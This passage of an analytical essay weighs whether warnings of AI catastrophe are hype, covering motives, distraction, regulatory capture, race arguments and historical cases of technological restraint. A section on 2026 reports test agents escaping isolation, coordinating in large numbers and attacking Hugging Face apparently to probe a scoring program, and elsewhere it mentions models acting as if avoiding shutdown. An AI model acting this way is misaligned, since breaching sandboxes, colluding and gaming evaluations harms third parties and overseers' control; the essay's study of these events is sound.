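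In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much harsher. They think that p(doom), shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity, rests on fantasy, and they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to notice daily harms. One of their examples of these harms is the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched her to footage of a car thief.

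James O'Sullivan puts more weight on politics in his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that the people who build AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect in 2026, complains that "boosters" and "doomers" both proclaim the technology's awesome power, and that the industry's story makes technical advance seem like a law of nature.

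Ball is right that both groups claim AI will be transformative, but many of the people he calls doomers reject the claim that it is inevitable. He mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The title is a conditional, and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build superhuman AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject both the utopian and the catastrophic picture of AI, but their objection is that the forecast is wrong, whatever anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that both pictures treat AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of it.

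### Whether danger sells

A warning that AI could escape human control implies that the technology is powerful, but also that its maker can't control it. Most buyers would consider that a defect, and companies don't usually advertise a product by saying it might fail.

Serazio's own research also gives reason to doubt that fear sells AI to consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing a child's fan letter. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular, which makes fear an odd way to win customers. If warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, they probably sell it to investors, who may care more about how powerful the technology is than how pleasant it is to have around. O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is plausible,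 but Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest, since it has built OpenAI's models into many of its products.

Seymour attacks the premise about power more directly. He argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that criti-hype relies on confusing the goals researchers ascribe to a model with goals that cause its behaviour. He accepts that ascribing goals to a model can predict its behaviour well in circumstances researchers have tested, but that is most of what the safety argument requires. If a system reliably behaves as though it were avoiding being switched off, its operators have a problem whether or not it wants anything. Seymour's objection is stronger against predictions about untested circumstances, including predictions of extinction.

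### What a motive proves

A claim can serve someone's interest and still be true. A company that sells flood barriers benefits when people fear the river, but its interest doesn't affect whether the river will flood. That interest is still a good reason to give the company's testimony less weight, and it is possible to say how much less.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI leads to disaster, which is odds of 1 to 9. On hearing a warning, she should multiply those odds by

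chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if the danger is not real

If a company would issue the warning whether or not the danger is real, a listener who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should stay at 10 per cent. A researcher with nothing to sell might be four times as likely to speak up if the danger is real as if it is not. His warning would take her to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others. A suspect motive is a reason to ignore a warning and keep one's earlier estimate, not to lower it. A listener who drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent on learning that the speaker owns shares has treated the warning as evidence of safety.

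Many warnings come from people who own no shares in AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a rebuttal from October 2026, cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. The rebuttal also lists people who left AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up a lot of money too. Yann LeCun, the most prominent pioneer of the field to dismiss the danger, has a commercial interest in AI himself, as he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

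This is strong evidence against a corporate plot but weaker evidence that the warnings are accurate, because people without shares can have other stakes. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good, have put large sums into AI safety research, and he thinks young researchers follow that money. People with no stake can also be mistaken. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (May 2026), Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Sanders for hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". Sanders wants to halt the industry's most advanced work, so he can hardly be trying to raise its share prices. The only charge left against him is Vinsel's original one, credulity, and a critic can support it only by showing that he is wrong about AI.

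### Distraction

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. O'Sullivan applies it to legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but its strongest obligations applied to very large models and to future systems above a threshold of computing power. Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. O'Sullivan argues that, meanwhile, the laws protecting workers from algorithmic surveillance became less and less adequate. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, as saying that people who build rules around a fantasy of the future "lose sight of where the real power lies".

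The journal *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price concedes that time and money are finite, but replies that sensible governance has to deal with both kinds of risk and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later.

It looks doubtful that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms, since Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such distraction in their survey experiments. The effect on legislators is harder to assess. A committee can't spend the same hours on both superintelligence and facial recognition, but interest in one subject may also help get the other onto the agenda. Narayanan once believed the distraction argument and has since said publicly that he was wrong. In his view, campaigners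 on present harms and on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's efforts in Washington, even though they generally don't want to work together.

*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that AI consists of political projects and that removing all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. It warns that critics who spend their time showing that the machines are less impressive than advertised may also be distracting people, because even a crude system can get a pregnant woman arrested.

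### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it to work in its favour. Some people, including some who want faster AI development, suspect that the biggest AI companies stress the danger so that governments will demand expensive tests and licences that smaller rivals can't afford. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied to AI an old economists' story about "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists campaign to ban the sale of alcohol because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers quietly support them because a ban is good for business.

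The story is useful because it applies even when the Baptists are sincere. Sincere warnings can lead to rules that serve incumbents, and some people who take the danger seriously worry about this. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation against existential risk hadn't thought very much about how regulatory capture might make that risk worse. If a government licensed only two or three developers and came to depend on them, it might struggle to restrain them.

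The companies' lobbying record fits the suspicion badly. California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing for the largest models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. An essay excerpted in *AIs and alignment with human values* reports that OpenAI was lobbying for less regulation even as it publicly asked governments to do more. This is hypocritical if true, but a company that expected strict rules to crush its competitors would presumably have lobbied for them. A rule that applies only above a threshold of computing power also exempts most small firms.

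Critics also disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. Price quotes the *Nature* editorial's claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", whereas the capture theory depends on the warnings strengthening those arguments. Both claims could hold if the warnings led to rules for imaginary systems instead of rules for real ones, which is roughly O'Sullivan's view. But on that view the rules are useless, so they wouldn't keep competitors out.

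### Price's principle

Price's main argument is a rule of risk management that applies whatever the motives of the person giving the warning. The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather would damage the seals in its booster rockets, and NASA officials told the engineers they were appalled by the recommendation to delay the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated that the real rate was nearer 1 in 100.

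For AI, Price suggests a standard from commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights take off each day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, which makes roughly one for every 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk when the whole species is at stake. A 10 per cent chance of disaster exceeds it a million times over. Even a reader who is 99.9 per cent sure that the people giving that estimate are talking nonsense is left with

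0.1% × 10% = 1 in 10,000

which is still a thousand times too high.

The obvious objection to so low a bar is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and that one has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. Critics dispute this. Bender complains in Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed", with journalists deferring to people in the industry and grouping everyone else together as sceptics. If the probability estimates are fantasy, as she and Hanna think, their size does not answer the objection.

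Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations and a habit of describing machines as if they were people. This suggests that the numbers have a weak basis, at least in academic journals. But they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place. They also write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is a strange claim, because both men have ridiculed the concern. It seems to come from treating everyone who expects a great deal from AI as one camp.

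The main limit of Price's principle is that it covers what to take seriously but not what to do about it. Attention takes little effort, so heeding a false alarm does little harm, but a drastic policy can do much more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strong measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality. They would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. A person could accept Price's view of attention and still agree with them about policy.

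### What 2026 adds

How far the warnings exaggerate depends partly on what AI systems can do, and more evidence of that emerged in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

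Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress investors. That may be true, but in this case the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about extinction. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

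Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against the AI industry, goes too far in saying there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, which gives sceptical readers some reason to discount them. Independent evidence is more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

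It has therefore become harder to dismiss dangerous AI as imaginary, but forecasts of extinction still go well beyond anything that has happened. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, takes roughly this position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and accepts that many other risks are real. He values Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies believe, but thinks some of Coxon's claims lie outside his expertise.

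Jones worries that after years of such predictions, people no longer know what to believe. That would undermine all warnings, including the ones about present harms that he wants people to hear.

### "If powerful AI is coming regardless"

Altman and Amodei were afraid of AI before they had any to sell, which counts against the theory that executives invented the danger to sell it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before he started OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* also reproduces a 2013 debate about the subject that included Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time.

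Seymour better explains how the fear and the business fit together: "The risk is the justification". By this reasoning, if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, conscientious people ought to build it before anyone worse does. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

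Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety, justifies its existence as a calculated bet in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

There is a real case for this. A company with a leading model can study dangers that don't appear in weaker ones, show that safety measures are affordable, and speak to governments with authority. Whether the bet is a good one depends on what it does to the race. Entering makes the world safer only if

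s × (R − r) > a

In an example with invented figures, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company's entry has a 30 per cent chance of giving it a lead that a careless one would otherwise have had, entering removes 3 percentage points of risk. If its entry also adds more than 3 points by making the race faster and more crowded, the company has made matters worse.

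Even if AI is coming whatever a company does, the company can still make things worse by affecting how fast it arrives and how carefully people prepare. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a 2023 discussion among effective altruists, observed that the frontrunners in the feared race were all AI safety companies, and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into making AI more capable. The commenter concluded that the AI safety community had created the race. That is probably an exaggeration, because Google was spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed. Still, people founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google's DeepMind with AI, and others founded Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI, which added two competitors to the race.

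### Grace's case for slowing down, and the replies

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers mentioned above, questioned the premise in a December 2022 essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI". She thought people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without much thought. Many of them had hoped to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, she argued, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people.

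She gave several arguments against the assumption that nobody could slow AI. People have held back other technologies that looked valuable, such as human cloning. Slowing also comes in degrees and needn't begin with a treaty. One option she listed was for people to stop devoting their own lives or millions of dollars to speeding AI up. She also doubted that the situation was an arms race. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, but if an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, including the people who built it, a country gains nothing by building one first unless its AI is much safer than its rival's. A country that believed the warnings would then have a selfish reason to hold back.

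Three objections to slowing down became common soon afterwards. In February 2023 OpenAI argued in "Planning for AGI and beyond" that it might be safer to develop AI sooner, because if companies stop while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up and progress may come in a sudden jump when they start again. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, added in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023) that safety researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on, and that a pause without worldwide agreement would move the work to countries with looser rules.

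These are serious objections, and the worry about other countries is the hardest to answer. The jump is less certain, since chipmakers would probably invest less if their largest customers stopped training bigger models. But none of the three shows that AI is coming regardless of what anyone does. The worry about other countries applies only to a pause without worldwide agreement. A pause that could cause a dangerous jump, or deprive safety researchers of a year's worth of models, would have large effects on how AI develops. Anyone who opposes a pause for those reasons is arguing that restraint would be harmful, so they can't also claim that it would be futile.

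### When the same speaker asks for restraint

A company that justifies its work by saying that AI is coming regardless is in an awkward position when it asks the world to slow down. Amodei's position is consistent, because he thinks that AI will arrive but that its pace is open, but most people won't read him carefully enough to see this. Those who already doubt the danger ask why anyone who believed in it would keep building AI, and conclude that the warning is hype. People who accept the danger hear from a leading authority that somebody will build it anyway. According to O'Sullivan, each company then points to a less careful competitor, until "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". Speaker Johnson's case against a moratorium rests on the same premise, with China as the less careful competitor.

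The rationale for staying at the frontier also has no stopping point. However dangerous the technology becomes, somebody less careful is probably working on it, and the rationale gets stronger as the danger grows because it matters more who is in front.

Belief in inevitability can defeat restraint inside a company too. In 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, feared that AI companies would race each other and neglect safety, so he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* quotes the New Yorker's account, in which Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Anyone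 who thinks the technology is coming regardless, and that the right people must get there first, will find those questions reasonable.

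## Historical cases in which restraint was called futile

The race argument is much older than AI. American officials used it about the hydrogen bomb and again about the supersonic airliner. Enough time has passed to judge how far they were right. For each technology, this section describes who said that nobody could stop it, who urged caution, how other people received them, and what happened.

### The hydrogen bomb

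In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to answer with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the bombs of the day.

These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met at the end of October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse the effort. They objected that the weapon's power had no limit, so using it would mean killing civilians in vast numbers. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor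 Rabi, opposed the weapon just as strongly but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

The committee's majority answered the race argument by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate with comparable damage from its large stock of atomic bombs. This reply did not depend on Soviet restraint. Fermi and Rabi added that a pledge could be worthwhile even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect another country's test.

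Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, warned Truman that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. The commissioners split three to two against the programme. They sent the question to the president because, according to their report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it could not "be finally resolved within the Commission".

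On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, he asked whether the Russians could do it. When told they could, he said there was no choice. The committee had already allowed that the Russians might succeed, so his question didn't address its argument. But military chiefs and many in Congress were also pressing Truman for the bomb, and he might have approved it even without a race.

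The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but its report stayed secret until the 1970s, and the public heard almost nothing of the warning. Oppenheimer, the committee's chairman, was questioned about the report at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked whether the sentence about never producing a super bomb had opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer said. "It opposed the program." The hearing board called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, but the commission withdrew his clearance mainly on grounds of character and associations.

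The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Soviet physicists had started work before Truman made his decision, and Andrei Sakharov, one of them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. Strauss and McMahon were therefore probably right that the Soviet Union would build the weapon whatever America did. The committee was too hopeful in thinking it by no means certain that the Russians would have one within a decade.

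Restraint may still have been worthwhile. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, reviewed the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), after the report of the advisory committee that opposed it became public. He concluded that the committee had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited, watched for a Soviet test and caught up within a few years, protected in the meantime by its atomic bombs. If he was right, trying to avoid the weapon carried little risk, though the chance of success was small. His account of what might have happened can't be checked, and a president who waited and turned out to be wrong would have faced heavy criticism.

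### The supersonic airliner

The physicist Lee DuBridge was one of the six who signed the majority opinion in 1949. Twenty years later, as President Nixon's science adviser, he had to give an opinion on another technology that his superiors believed was coming anyway.

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. On 4 June 1963 the American airline Pan Am reserved six of them, and the next day President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport, or SST. He said that competition from across the Atlantic had spurred his decision. Invention and Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports that he said privately, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

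*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, traces the supersonic transport (SST) programme to a widespread belief in the aircraft industry, the air force and the aviation agencies that the SST was the next inevitable advance. Officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature and might make flying more expensive and noisier, but they saw no way out of the competition. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used in his proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy named three grounds for stopping it: insoluble technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not tolerate.

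A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave, heard as a sonic boom, along a strip of ground tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed compensation for broken glass and plaster. General Jewell Maxwell, the official in charge of the supersonic transport (SST), said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted the unpleasant side effects of earlier advances in transport. Meanwhile, the weight of Boeing's design had risen from the 350,000 pounds Kennedy had specified to 750,000, which made the boom stronger.

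William Shurcliff, a physicist, led the first organised opposition. In 1967 he helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran in his evenings. He addressed 4,000 newsletters at a time on a machine he had built in his attic. Newspapers printed his press releases, but for three years he had little effect on Congress.

When Nixon took office in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the American supersonic transport programme. One panel concluded that the foreign competition that had prompted the programme was not materialising, since the Concorde's prospects were "very much in doubt". A second, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the government's support. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that the government should not subsidise a device that was neither commercially attractive nor accepted by the public.

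Nixon went ahead, announcing on 23 September 1969 that "the supersonic transport is going to be built" (transcript from the American Presidency Project). He said the question was whether people would fly in American ones or "in the transports of other nations". His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Congressman Henry Reuss got the papers of the first one released, but Congress still approved the money by the usual wide margin. DuBridge publicly changed his position, telling another congressman "I am a soldier" and explaining that the president had made up his mind.

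Up to this point, the supersonic airliner fits van Lente's account of promises that become requirements. The doubters had good evidence, some of it from the government's own experts, and it had made no difference, but they won within the next eighteen months.

Several things changed in 1970. In May, Russell Train, chairman of the White House's environmental council, testified that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the water content of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 per cent and might damage the ozone layer. An aide to Senator William Proxmire, the programme's main opponent in the Senate, said Train's testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to fears that people had dismissed as scare stories. Garwin testified that the aircraft would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. Campaigners recruited fifteen well-known economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth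 Galbraith, and sent each congressman a map showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes for the SST than it got back in contracts. It was also an election year, with a weak economy and a new environmental movement.

The programme's defenders kept arguing that supersonic travel was certain. Magruder (1970), the programme's new head, told reporters in a July speech, *The SST and the Good Earth*, that people would travel supersonic "be they the Concorde or the 2707" (Boeing's model). He called the comparison of the plane's noise with that of fifty jumbo jets "scientific mischief", because loudness doesn't add up in that way. But he also promised about $27.6 million of research on noise and the atmosphere, with answers before any decision on production, so critics won a concession even from a man who thought supersonic travel was certain. Senator Barry Goldwater accused the scientists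 of using the same scare techniques as the opponents of the hydrogen bomb, an odd comparison because their campaign included Garwin, who had drawn up the design for the first hydrogen bomb test.

The House approved funding for the supersonic transport (SST) by 176 votes to 172 in May 1970, but the Senate refused it in December. Time's *How the SST Died* recounts that Nixon telephoned a wavering senator to plead for the aircraft before the Senate voted again in March 1971. The House ended the funding by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. The government had by then spent nearly a billion dollars on the project. When the administration tried to revive it in May, the Senate rejected it by a wider margin, 58 to 37, as Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported.

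Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had changed sides. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental objections would have been enough to defeat the programme on their own. Politicians may flatter themselves when they explain past votes, but his conclusion fits the sequence of events. Nixon's claim that somebody would build the aircraft hardly changed between the easy vote of 1969 and the defeat of 1971, so it can't explain both results. The claim may have helped to protect the programme while few people were paying attention, but it was not enough to save it after public attention grew.

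Nixon was right that someone would build a supersonic airliner. The Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 both entered service in the mid-1970s. But *The Other SSTs*, in Invention and Technology, reports that the two programmes produced only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s, with enormous subsidies. Pan Am and TWA dropped their Concorde options in 1973. Goldwater's prediction that the United States would lose its world lead in building airliners within ten years proved wrong. The mistake was the transformation claim, that supersonic travel would matter so much that whoever lacked it would lose the industry. The race argument depends on that claim, and fails without it even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

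In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land, which also limited where the Concorde could earn money. The ban had been in place for half a century when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025. He wrote in the order about leading the world in supersonic flight.

### Genes, lasers and the spread of the bomb

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory. Critics of the pause mostly objected that the hazards were guesswork and that scientists should choose their own experiments. Few seem to have argued that nobody could stop the work, and researchers apparently kept to the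 pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded safety rules. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the following year and later relaxed them when the feared accidents didn't happen. Researchers in a competitive field had therefore stopped these experiments for some months, though few laboratories could do the work at the time and many of them relied on the same funders. The episode is a better precedent for a pause than for a ban, because Berg and his colleagues never wanted the work to stop for good.

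Human cloning is a better example of a futility claim. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, a few fertility doctors said they would clone people, and one, Panos Zavos, said in 2001 that the genie was out of the bottle. An American bioethics commission had already asked for a ban. Biologists who cloned animals warned of dead and deformed babies, and with reason, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Dozens of governments heeded the warnings and outlawed the practice, though the US Congress never passed a federal ban. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human being. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology is probably not the only obstacle. But hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and the people who might pay for one would bear much of the risk themselves.

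The outcome for genetically modified crops varied by continent. In 2001 Don Westfall, an American food-industry consultant, told a newspaper that the industry hoped to flood the market until people gave up resisting. European campaigners, shoppers and supermarkets kept resisting, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules, but European farmers still grow very little of these crops, mostly maize in Spain. Farmers elsewhere plant them on nearly 200 million hectares, and European livestock eat imported modified soya. Westfall's forecast was therefore roughly right for the world as a whole, though not for European farming. Whether this counts as successful restraint depends on whether the aim was to keep the crops out of Europe or to stop them from being grown anywhere.

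Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The Red Cross and Sweden had campaigned for a ban for years, while opponents objected that blinding a man is kinder than killing him and that a ban would interfere with useful military lasers. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale, and the American army was developing one. That autumn the Pentagon changed its position, and states adopted a protocol prohibiting lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. More than a hundred states have since joined. The protocol still allows range-finders, target markers and temporary dazzlers, so armies gave up rather little, which surely made agreement easier.

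In the last case, the forecaster wanted to prevent what he predicted. In March 1963 Kennedy told a press conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. His forecast was conditional, since he said "unless we are successful" and was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, though people sometimes cite it as a failed claim of inevitability. It is closer to what Merton described, a prediction that leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. The test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, American promises to defend allies, threats to withdraw those promises, and the expense of a bomb probably all helped, but historians can't easily separate their effects.

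### Two collections

Two projects have gathered cases of this kind with AI in mind. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes his search for strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In a later comment, Maas put the number of candidates at about 160, many of which still needed considerable analysis. They include an early Soviet version of the internet, Edward Teller's plans for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

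These criteria are broad. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it. Neither is the kind of restraint that would help someone worried about AI. Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases people gave up a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would cost too much, in others because of quarrels inside a government, and only in a few because of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

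AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a much stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* accepts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. As of October 2023, the project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contained three investigated cases: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It included genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that had not yet been investigated.

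The sums in the three cases are large. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. It attributes the restraint mainly to social causes. Most climate scientists avoided the subject because of a taboo, until the editor of a leading journal broke it in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also lean towards refusal, because they are blamed when they approve something harmful and get little credit when they approve something good. The essay's main caveat is that no single company or country could have collected most of the benefit, which weakened the incentive for any one of them to pursue it.

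The essay also describes some of this restraint as a mistake, and says that blocking reactors leads to thousands of deaths a year. These cases are evidence that people can hold technologies back, but not that they choose the right ones.

Neither project limited its cases to those in which someone had called restraint futile at the time. Maas writes that many people considered the technologies inevitable, but testing futility claims requires knowing who made them in each case, and when.

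### Cheap to give up, and unlike AI

A sceptic can say that people give up only technologies they don't much want. The supersonic airliner would have lost money, few people want cloned children, and blinding lasers won't win a war. Maas says electric cars lost out a century ago partly because buyers found petrol engines more manly, but electric cars also had poor batteries.

This is a good objection to copying these cases, but it doesn't make the futility claims right. Magruder said that people would fly supersonic and that Americans could only choose whose aircraft they sat in. He didn't add that this depended on cheap tickets. If weak demand was going to limit the technology anyway, the people who called it unstoppable were still wrong, and those who believed them spent a billion dollars. Maas adds that hindsight makes the objection look stronger than it is, because once a project is dead,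 people remember it as never having been viable. Congress gave up the SST when thousands of jobs were at stake and two rivals were flying prototypes.

But demand for AI is strong. One reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that draws on nuclear regulation, points out in a comment that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, far sooner than the owner of a reactor. Maas found that countries and companies have more often held back unilaterally when a project was long, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way, or when one institution controlled it. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies and countries are working on it.

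AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, because a finished model is a file, while a weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Training the largest models still takes big, visible data centres, but AI Impacts notes that an inspector might struggle to tell whether a data centre is being used to train an AI or update a search engine.

Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI. A country that halves its number of nuclear reactors roughly halves the danger from them. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, it would not be enough to match the restraint achieved with nuclear weapons, which nine states have instead of twenty or more. All this makes AI a harder case than any in the two collections, except possibly the hydrogen bomb, which was built despite calls for restraint.

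### How often the claim is wrong

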